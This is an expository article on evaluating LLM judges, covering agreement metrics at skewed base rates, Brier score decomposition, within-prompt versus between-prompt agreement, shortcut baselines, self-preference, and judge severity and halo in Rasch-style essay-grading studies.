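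These alternatives remove the paradox by again crediting judges for repeating the common label. At a base rate of 5%, the always-"safe" judge has a PABAK of 0.90 and an AC1 of 0.95, while the judge that finds 40 of the 50 harmful outputs has a PABAK of 0.79 and an AC1 of 0.87. The metrics can show that raters rarely disagree, but a team that used them to choose a judge of rare behaviors would choose the always-"safe" judge, which finds no harmful outputs.

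A negative alpha can also reflect real disagreement rather than a skewed scale. Damo and colleagues see real disagreement in their human raters' safety ratings of the English replies, which had an alpha of −0.37 and matched exactly in only 46.3% of comparisons. Publishing the full table of labels lets readers tell whether skew or disagreement produced a negative alpha. No formula can measure discrimination from two or three positive cases, so when they are scarce, the remedy is to collect more and report how many there were.

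### Judges that give probabilities

Some judges report how likely an output is to be harmful instead of answering yes or no. Researchers can take this probability from the model's next-word probabilities, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does for safety judges, or ask the model to state it. The *Brier score*, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the gold label, with harmful counted as 1 and safe as 0.

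*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the score to Brier in 1950 and its standard division into three parts to Murphy in 1973. Murphy is the same meteorologist who later told the story of Finley's tornado forecasts. To calculate the parts, we group the cases by the probability that the judge gave. If group k has nₖ of the n cases, an average stated probability of fₖ and a true rate of oₖ, and the overall base rate is o, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) writes the division as

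Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term, *calibration error*, is zero if 30% of the outputs that the judge calls 30% likely to be harmful are harmful, and likewise for every other probability. The second term, *resolution*, measures how far the true rates in the groups differ from the base rate. It is the term that reflects discrimination, and it is subtracted because it reduces the error. The third term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the base rate.

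We can illustrate all three with the judge in the four-cell table. We first treat its verdicts as probabilities of 1 and 0, and then, as in the earlier example, replace each verdict with the true rate of harm among the outputs that received it.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts treated as 1 and 0 | 0.0670 | 0.0095 | 0.0475 | 0.1050 |
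| Verdicts replaced by the true rates | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.0475 | 0.0380 |
| 5% for every output | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The replacement removes all the calibration error and leaves resolution unchanged. This is another form of Cronbach's advice about shrinking the spread of predictions. A low calibration error isn't enough to show that a judge discriminates, since a judge that gives the base rate for every output is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between any of them.

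Resolution doesn't depend on a threshold, but its maximum depends on the base rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that resolution ranges from 0 to 0.25 when half the cases are positive. At a base rate of 5%, it can't exceed 0.0475. Dividing resolution by uncertainty puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, but the result still depends on the base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge in the table would score 0.49 at a base rate of 50% but scores 0.20 at 5%. AUC is the safer choice for comparing judges across datasets.

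In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) give an example in which the Brier score hides a large difference in discrimination. They had a small language model answer questions, about 81% of them correctly, and compared several ways of estimating whether each answer was right. These included asking the same model to judge its answers and training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity.

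| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| LLM judge | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
| The base rate for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

By the Brier score, the classifier is no better than always stating the base rate, and the judge is slightly better than both. But the classifier has more than twice the judge's resolution, and calibration error is easier to fix than poor resolution. With some labeled cases, developers can replace each stated probability with the rate they observe at that level, which would lower the classifier's Brier score to roughly 0.10 but the judge's only to about 0.13. This conversion can't separate good and bad answers that a judge gave the same score. The LLM judge used only 13 different values for 10,705 answers, so many answers were tied.

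The classifier had the advantage of training on labeled answers from the same two datasets, and the judge had only two billion parameters. On the 164 answers from the smaller dataset, which tests common misconceptions, the judge had an AUC of 0.66 and the classifier 0.62. With so few answers, that difference is too small to show which was better.

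## How much agreement comes from knowing the prompt or category?

Even on a metric that doesn't depend on the overall base rate, such as Youden's J, a judge can score higher by knowing the base rates of groups of cases, such as the answers to one kind of prompt.

Suppose a set contains 500 replies to requests for insults and 500 replies to requests for jokes. Of these, 450 of the insult replies and 50 of the joke replies break a harassment policy. Judge C looks only at the category, so it flags every reply to an insult request and no reply to a joke request. Judge R reads the replies without knowing the category, and in each category it flags 80% of the violations and 20% of the other replies.

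| | Judge C (category only) | Judge R (reads replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Youden's J, all replies | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Youden's J, insult requests | 0 | 0.60 |
| Youden's J, joke requests | 0 | 0.60 |

Judge C does best on every overall metric, but it doesn't distinguish between replies to insult requests. Used as a filter, it would block all 50 acceptable replies to insult requests and allow all 50 jokes that break the policy.

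### Agreement between groups and within them

The *law of total covariance* separates knowledge of the groups from discrimination inside them. Let V be the judge's verdict and G the gold label, each 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and let X be the group. Then

Cov(V, G) = Cov(E[V | X], E[G | X]) + E[Cov(V, G | X)]

E[V | X] is the share of a group's outputs that the judge flags, and E[G | X] is the share that are violations. The first term, the between-group part, is large when the judge flags more outputs in groups with more violations. The second term, the within-group part, is the average covariance within the groups.

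With yes-or-no labels, J equals Cov(V, G) divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall base rate, so J splits in the same way. Judge C flags 100% of one category and 0% of the other, so its flag rates are 0.5 above and below their average. The true rates are 90% and 10%, which are 0.4 above and below their average. The between-group covariance is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.25 gives a between-group part of 0.80 for J. The within-group part is zero because C's verdicts never vary within a category.

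| | Between categories | Within categories | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Judge R | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| A perfect judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A judge can have a large between-group part without guessing from the category, because a judge that labels replies correctly also gets the group rates roughly right. Judge R has no information about which category a reply belongs to, yet almost two-thirds of its J lies between categories. Even for a perfect judge, the share is 64%. Judge C's guessing shows in its within-group part, which is zero when it could have been as high as 0.36.

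The between-group part can be interpreted as similar to Cronbach's stereotype accuracy, since a judge can score well on both by knowing what is typical. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) applies the split to LLM judges and relates it to warnings by Robinson (1950) and Simpson (1951) that a correlation over a whole population can differ from the correlation within its groups.

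Cronbach split squared error, which includes errors in a judge's average level (elevation) and exaggerated spread, whereas covariance ignores the average level. He had every target answer every question, while an AI output usually belongs to only one prompt. If the same models answer all the prompts, we can treat the models as targets and the prompts as questions. Agreement between prompts corresponds to stereotype accuracy, and agreement within prompts combines differential elevation (which models give better answers overall) with differential accuracy (which model does unusually well on which prompt). A judge could therefore do well within prompts just by favoring answers from the strongest model.

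### Choosing the best of four answers

Developers often have a model write several answers to a prompt and let a judge pick one. Only agreement within prompts helps with this choice.

Landesberg tested this use on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers: two from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge that Landesberg identifies as GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100.

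The judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, and 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Landesberg also calculated *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random picking that a judge achieves, where always picking the best answer scores 100%. The judge's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. It used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

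We can work out how much of the overall correlation came from within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so

r = r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The within-prompt correlation is 0.267, which makes the second term 0.059, or about an eighth of the overall correlation of 0.471. That share is small partly because of the data, since even a judge that matched the reference scores perfectly would get only 19% of its correlation from within prompts. The low within-prompt correlation is therefore better evidence of weakness than the small share.

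The scoring format may be partly to blame. Landesberg also showed the judge 7,000 pairs of answers side by side and asked which was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On 3,662 of these pairs, the judge's separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed. Side by side, the judge nearly always chose one of the two, and its accuracy was 78.5%. (About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes both recovery figures higher than they would be for similar answers.)

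### What were the reference scores?

Landesberg says only that the reference scores came stored with the answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to describe the same collection, with about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers. Its reference scores are GPT-5's ratings of each answer, not human votes, and its judge is GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model.

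The main results more likely describe GPT-4.1-nano as the judge than GPT-5. If Landesberg used those reference scores with GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5 agreed surprisingly poorly with itself. Landesberg also reports running the judge at temperature 0, which, according to the 2025 paper, was used for GPT-4.1-nano but unavailable for GPT-5. When Landesberg separately compared GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5.2, the correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as in the main test. In a small test on 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8%, not 21.0%.

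The main figures therefore probably measure how well one model agrees with another, and they are weak evidence about GPT-5 as a judge. If GPT-4.1-nano gave the separate scores and GPT-5 made the side-by-side choices, some of the improvement in the side-by-side test also came from using a better judge. Ties lose information, but side-by-side judging doesn't reliably recover it. In two smaller tests where Landesberg clearly used one model for both formats, comparing all the pairs among four answers did worse than scoring each answer. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% for comparing pairs and 26.2% for scoring. With GPT-5 on the 40 prompts, it was 68.6% for comparing pairs and 79.8% for scoring.

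The gap between overall and within-prompt correlations doesn't depend on the identity of that one judge. Landesberg found it with five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
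| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5, if GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. Claude Sonnet 4 has slightly higher recovery and overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini, but a lower correlation within prompts.

Landesberg also used a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, all objectively labeled right or wrong. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, a smaller gap than in the main test. Only 30% of the variance in these labels was between problems, so knowing which problems were hard contributed less to the overall correlation.

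Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't help the judge choose. When Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores to fit the reference scores better without changing their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

Within-prompt results also depend on which answers the judge has to compare. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart. Developers should test a judge on answers as similar to each other as those it will have to choose between.

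### Hiding the answer from the judge

A low within-prompt correlation shows that a judge has trouble telling answers to the same prompt apart, but not that the judge relied on the prompt. If all the answers to a prompt are bad, a judge that reads only the answers will also give them all low scores.

Researchers can shuffle a judge's existing verdicts at random among outputs in the same group and recalculate the metric, without collecting new verdicts. Shuffling preserves how often the judge flags each group but removes any connection between a verdict and a particular output. The resulting drop in the metric measures how much the judge's agreement depends on telling apart outputs in the same group. In the example above, Judge C's J would stay at 0.80, while Judge R's would fall from 0.60 to about 0.38.

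Researchers can also build a baseline without access to the output. Machine translation researchers have used this method to check automatic metrics for scoring translations. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced "sentinel" metrics, which receive only part of the information needed to judge a translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports how three of them performed in a 2024 comparison of 26 metrics for English-to-German translation.

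One sentinel received only the English source text, so it gave every translation of a text the same score. It had learned from earlier human ratings which texts tend to get good translations. Its correlation with human scores over all translations was 0.262, which ranked it 13th of 26, ahead of widely used metrics such as BLEU (0.149) and BERTScore (0.201). Among translations of the same text, its correlation was zero.

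Researchers in this field have long known that the choice of grouping matters. *Ties Matter* (2023) describes how the annual translation conference WMT traditionally calculated a correlation for each source text and averaged the results, but in 2021 pooled all the translations instead. Averaging can be unreliable because each text has only a few translations. If all but one are perfect, a trivial error in the last one can determine the correlation for that text.

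DiIanni and Deutsch therefore take the score difference between each pair of translations of the same text, pool these differences across texts, and calculate a single correlation. If every text has the same number of translations, the result equals Landesberg's within-prompt correlation. The pooled correlation is defined even when a judge gives all the translations of one text the same score.

Another sentinel saw only the translation, so it could judge whether the German was fluent but not whether it was accurate. Its correlation on DiIanni and Deutsch's measure was still 0.22. Within-group metrics rule out guessing from the prompt, but a judge can still score above zero by attending to style.

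*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes a similar test of reward models, which are trained to score answers. Removing the question changed their scores for mathematical solutions relatively little, while cutting the solution down to its final answer changed them most. The scores may therefore have depended more on whether a solution was coherent than on whether it answered the question. However, a worked solution often reveals the question, so the models might still have had much of the information they needed.

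*What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) combines several of these tests. Five models judged 2,748 music clips from 31 generators on musical quality and on how well each clip matched its prompt. Fourteen music experts had already rated the clips. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the experts' ratings of other clips for the same prompts to estimate how well a judge could do by knowing only the prompt. The correlation was 0.08 for quality and 0.19 for matching the prompt.

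With the audio removed, the judges' correlations with the experts were between 0.01 and 0.05 for quality and between 0.02 and 0.07 for matching the prompt. With the audio, the correlations for quality were between 0.11 and 0.31. Knowing the prompt therefore contributed very little to these judges' agreement with the experts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then replaced each clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt. If a judge uses the audio, its scores should track the experts' ratings of the new clip. All five judges' scores did this for how well the clip matched the prompt, but only two judges' scores clearly did for quality. When the experts' quality rating of the new clip was one standard deviation higher, the score from the strongest judge, Qwen3-Omni, was on average 0.24 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.07 for the rating of the original clip.

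The music study also shows why within-group results need a human comparison. A single expert's quality ratings correlated 0.61 with the average of the other experts' ratings over all clips, but only 0.25 among clips from the same generator. Experts, too, agree more about which generators are good than about which of a generator's clips are good. Qwen3-Omni's within-generator correlation for how well clips match the prompt was low, at 0.34, but about the same as a single expert's, at 0.33.

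### Recognizing who wrote the answer

A judge that can't learn anything useful from the prompt can still guess from an answer's source. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which a judge watches a video, reads two descriptions of the emotions in it, and predicts which description a person preferred. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different models.

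Yang and colleagues built a baseline that judged pairs of video descriptions using only the names of the two models that had written them. On 1,625 pairs, it had a weighted F1 score of 65.5 out of 100. Judges trained for the task scored between 66.5 and 67.2, except for one trained to reason step by step, which scored 59.7. After they shuffled the model names, the baseline's score fell to 47.3.

The baseline works because people preferred some models' descriptions much more often than others', with win rates from 32% to 79%. The judges didn't see the models' names, but the writing style is enough to identify the model. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did so correctly for 99.5% of descriptions.

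On 552 of the pairs, the person preferred the description from the model with the lower win rate. The trained judges chose the description from the model with the higher win rate on 63–80% of these pairs. Yang and colleagues interpret this as reliance on style. But these pairs were selected because the human label was unusual, and each label came from one person, so some labels are probably mistakes that a careful judge would disagree with.

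A fairer test also includes the pairs where the person agreed with the win rates. If we treat the published scores as approximate accuracies, the text-only judge chose the usual winner on about 90% of the pairs where people did and on 80% of the pairs where they didn't. That gives a J of about 0.10, while the baseline's would be close to zero. For the best judge with video and sound, the figures are about 86% and 69%, a J of 0.17. The judges seem to use a little information beyond who wrote each description.

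Hiding the names of models may not stop a judge from favoring some of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLM judges ranked anonymous answers to medical questions and favored their own by an average of 1.24 places. Showing the names reduced this self-preference by only 0.09 places. Most of it must have come from the answers themselves, perhaps because the judges recognized their own style or write in the way they consider best.

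Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed prose style from the comparison by having ten models choose sets of constraints for a story from a shared list and then judge one another's choices. Without labels, the judges no longer favored their own choices. But they scored a set higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen it.

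False names can have much larger effects. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that attributing a text to the wrong model moved preferences by up to 50 percentage points, enough to reverse a ranking. The name Claude consistently raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Removing names is therefore a sensible precaution, but researchers also need to check whether a judge can tell good answers from bad ones when both come from the same model.

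### When knowing the prompt is useful

Within-prompt metrics leave out knowledge of which prompts tend to have good answers, but this knowledge is useful for some tasks. For example, a developer who wants the best 30% of a large collection as training data has to compare answers to different prompts.

Reward models may not learn this, because many of them train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the training depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt would therefore not affect its training.

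In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much scores depend on the prompt. They used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers, each rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 by one person. Prompts accounted for 26% of the variance in the human ratings but 45–65% in the scores of 18 reward models and LLM judges. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 60%. On the later HelpSteer2 dataset, human ratings hardly varied between prompts, yet Claude Sonnet 5.5's share was still 46%.

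An answer also tended to get a higher score when people had rated another answer to the same prompt highly, even after accounting for its own rating. We would expect this from a judge that partly scores the prompt. But an accurate judge might show the same pattern, because a single person's rating is noisy and the rating of a similar answer can carry information about quality.

The prompt-level differences still helped in selecting answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took four answers to each of 378 prompts and had six reward models select the best 30%. The selected answers had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's typical score from a separate set of answers and subtracted it from the score of each answer to that prompt. This left the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged, but the selected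 answers' average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It fell by 0.10 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and by 0.22 with Claude Haiku 5.5.

They also trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. The larger of the two sizes ordered 76.1% of same-prompt pairs correctly without this information and 75.3% with it. But the version with the information selected answers that people rated 0.12 points higher. A developer who chose between the two by within-prompt accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at selecting training data.

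## Do LLM judges differ more in leniency or in discrimination?

Two LLM judges often give different scores to the same output. One may be stricter about everything, or the two may disagree about which outputs are good. Adding a constant to one judge's scores fixes the first problem but not the second. Researchers can find out which problem is present by having several judges score the same cases.

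### A grid of judges and cases

Suppose three judges each score three outputs from 0 to 10:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Judge B | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Output's average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The last column shows each judge's severity. A averages one point above the panel and C one point below. The bottom row shows the panel's average score for each output. If the judges differed only in severity, C would give output 1 a 7 and output 2 a 5, one point below those averages. Instead, C gives both a 6. Departures from the scores that severity alone would predict are called *judge-by-case disagreement*. Differences between outputs make up 71% of the variance in these nine scores, severity 18% and judge-by-case disagreement 12%.

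The split only works if every judge scores every case. If A had scored only output 3 and C only output 1, their scores would be 5 and 6, and C would look like the more lenient judge.

Judge-by-case disagreement also includes noise, unless each judge scores every case more than once. It includes differences in how widely the judges spread their scores, even when they rank the outputs in the same order.

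A grid without gold scores also can't reveal errors that all the judges share, because these count as part of the output's quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that such errors are common. It compares three LLM judges and Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, with human labels on seven sets of graded cases. On all seven, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the labels. On chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, for example, their average weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the labels. Noise in the human labels may explain part of that gap.

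### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Subtracting averages treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. *Many-facet Rasch measurement*, which education researchers use to study examiners, drops this assumption and models the odds of each step up the scale:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₒ − αⱼ − δᵢ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that judge j gives case o a score of k on criterion i. θₒ is the case's quality, αⱼ is the judge's severity, δᵢ is how hard it is to score highly on the criterion, and τₖ is how hard it is to move from a score of k − 1 to k. If the other three terms cancel out, a judge with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give either of the two neighboring scores, while a judge with a severity of 1 chooses the higher one only 27% of the time.

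The formula has no term for discrimination. It assumes that every judge's scores rise equally steeply with quality, so a judge that can't tell cases apart still gets a severity estimate. Its failure to tell them apart appears in the *residuals*, the gaps between its actual scores and those the formula predicts.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted models of this kind to hate speech ratings from nine LLMs. The LLMs differed from human raters in severity, in how they used the rating scale, and in how much the order of the questions affected them.

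### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used both approaches to compare 12 LLM judges, having written down the hypotheses and tests beforehand. The judges scored student essays, so the results may not carry over to AI outputs such as chatbot answers. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with total scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, from the ASAP collection, in which two trained raters had scored every essay. Each judge scored each essay three times.

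On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. But the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Five of the twelve show the pattern:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Typical error | Typical error without the average difference |
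|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The last column follows from the published figures, since the squared error is the squared average difference plus the remaining squared error. Sonnet 4.6 has the largest typical error of all 12 judges before the average difference is removed and the smallest afterwards. Llama 3.3 has the largest error afterwards, about as large as the standard deviation of the human scores, so giving every essay the average human score would have been about as accurate. Llama 3.3's scores vary about as much as the human scores, which is too much for a correlation of 0.50 under Cronbach's rule about spread.

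The severity gap looks enormous beside the narrow band of correlations, but the variance shares are much closer:

| Source of variance in the ENEM scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay disagreement | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 7.8% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| Judge-by-topic disagreement | 1.0% |

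Severity has a standard deviation of about 64 points, and judge-by-essay disagreement has one of about 59. The figure of 219 is larger because it compares the two most extreme judges. The 12 judges had similar correlations with human scores, so they were about equally good at telling essays apart, but they differed over which essays were better. Two judges can each correlate 0.50 with human scores and still disagree about many essays.

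The judges still agreed with one another more than with people. The variance shares imply that two judges' scores, each averaged over three runs, would correlate at about 0.77. The human ENEM scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and noise in those scores lowers every judge's correlation with them. On the ASAP essays, the best judges correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two trained raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

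On the ASAP essays, the LLM judges also differed in severity far more than the trained human raters did. The two raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the LLM judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Some of that gap is expected, because 11 judges tend to span a wider range than two raters. Standard deviation gives a fairer comparison, and by that measure the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

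### New wording and new versions

A judge's severity can change with the wording of its instructions, which makes it harder to correct. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the judges kept almost the same order from lenient to strict (a rank correlation of 0.89), but after a similar change to the English instructions, the rank correlation was only 0.56.

New versions of a model also shifted its severity:

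| Change of version | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

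Sunkavalli predicted that severity would change while weighted kappa stayed the same, and reports that the prediction was wrong because kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases. But weighted kappa depends on severity as well as discrimination. The correlations, which ignore severity, changed by at most 0.03. Sonnet 4.6 ordered the essays slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 did, but its kappa was 0.11 lower because it was much stricter.

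If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its average score would fall by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well in both. The company hosting the models may also have changed its software, so the new model may not be the only cause of the drop. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of these five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift reliably would take about 100.

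### What calibration repaired

Sunkavalli also tested whether a small set of human-scored essays could be used to correct the judges' scores. Without correction, the judges' typical error on other essays averaged 191 points, worse than the error of about 180 from giving every essay the average human score. Subtracting each judge's average difference from the human scores, estimated from 100 essays, reduced the error to 160. Using only ten essays reduced it to 167. A linear correction, which can also change the spread of a judge's scores, reduced it to 154.

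A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of a judge's scores to the human distribution, did worse, with an error of 178. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but Cronbach's formula predicts almost the same error without assuming any overfitting. The judges' correlations average about 0.515. At that correlation, the formula gives an error of about 177 when a judge's scores are spread as widely as the human scores, and 154 at the spread that minimizes error.

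Correcting severity helped much less with pass-or-fail decisions about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. Subtracting its average difference from the human scores changed these shares to 10% and 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong by that standard.

A single correction may also be too strict for some essays and too lenient for others. On two of the four ASAP sets, the judges were harsher on better essays, and on another they were harsher on weaker ones.

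### Can judges keep criteria apart?

Halo, the spread of a general impression into separate scores, can also keep a judge from distinguishing between criteria. Sunkavalli measured it as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria, after the Rasch model had accounted for each essay's overall quality.

This correlation averaged 0.26 for the LLM judges on the ENEM essays and 0.15 for trained human raters on two of the ASAP sets. The plan was to count a gap of more than 0.10 as excess halo, so the LLM judges just met the definition with a gap of 0.11. But the two groups scored different essays, in different languages, with different rubrics.

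Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the same ASAP essays as the human raters, on the same criteria, and the result reversed. The judges' median was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the raters.

The second comparison may be unfair to the human raters. Their figures were between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli modeled them alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when the model also included the LLM judges. Because there are 11 LLM judges and only two people, the LLMs largely determine each essay's estimated quality. If a human rater likes an essay more than the LLMs do, all of that rater's scores for it will be higher than predicted, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether LLM judges show more halo than people.

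Asking about one criterion at a time seems to help. It cut the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in six of the cheaper judges. Some of this drop may come from noise, since separate answers have separate random errors.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the rubric. Four judges compared pairs of answers to questions from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chat questions. They scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict the verdicts from the five scores, allowing for nonlinear effects and interactions between criteria.

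| Judge | Variance in verdicts that its criterion scores don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

A high figure means that the judge either used something outside the rubric or gave noisy verdicts, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, so the five scores carried little more information than one.

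Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that judges can't separate the criteria, but accurate scores can be highly correlated too, as human scores for helpfulness and correctness are in HelpSteer2. Without human scores on the same five criteria, we can't tell how much of the correlation is halo. The four judges are also old, and newer ones may follow a rubric more closely.

### Do judges of AI outputs show the same pattern?

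Crossed studies of AI outputs are fewer, and their results depend heavily on how much guidance the judges have. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. All six configurations then graded all the answers. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in grades, differences in the judges' severity for 0.2%, and judge-by-answer disagreement for 4.3%.

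Disagreement here was about 20 times as large as severity, but both were small. The 95.6% includes differences between easy and hard questions, and the six settings come from only two models, so they aren't six independent judges. Still, when Lin added GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the average scores of all 12 configurations were between 84.5% and 88.9% of full marks, a span of about 4% of the scale, compared with 22% for the ENEM essays.

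The official answers seem to have made the judges more reliable and less lenient. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed grading criteria but left the official answer. The judges' reliability, measured as the share of variance that comes from differences between the graded answers, stayed at about 0.88. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.63 and the average score rose by 7% of full marks. Lin had no human grades for these answers, so the judges may have shared mistakes that went undetected.

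In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, a task with no official answer. They fitted one Rasch model to human ratings and another to ratings from 17 small open-weight judges. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. The rank correlation was 0.69 between the three human experts and the seven judges with at least seven billion parameters, so weak judges and non-expert raters probably explain much of the low figure.

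Cong and colleagues then examined the residuals, the differences between raters' scores and the statistical model's predictions after accounting for severity. The sizes of the residuals for people and for LLM judges had a rank correlation of only 0.09. The LLM judges had particular trouble with consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, while people had more trouble with coherence. Correcting the judges' severity would not remove these differences.

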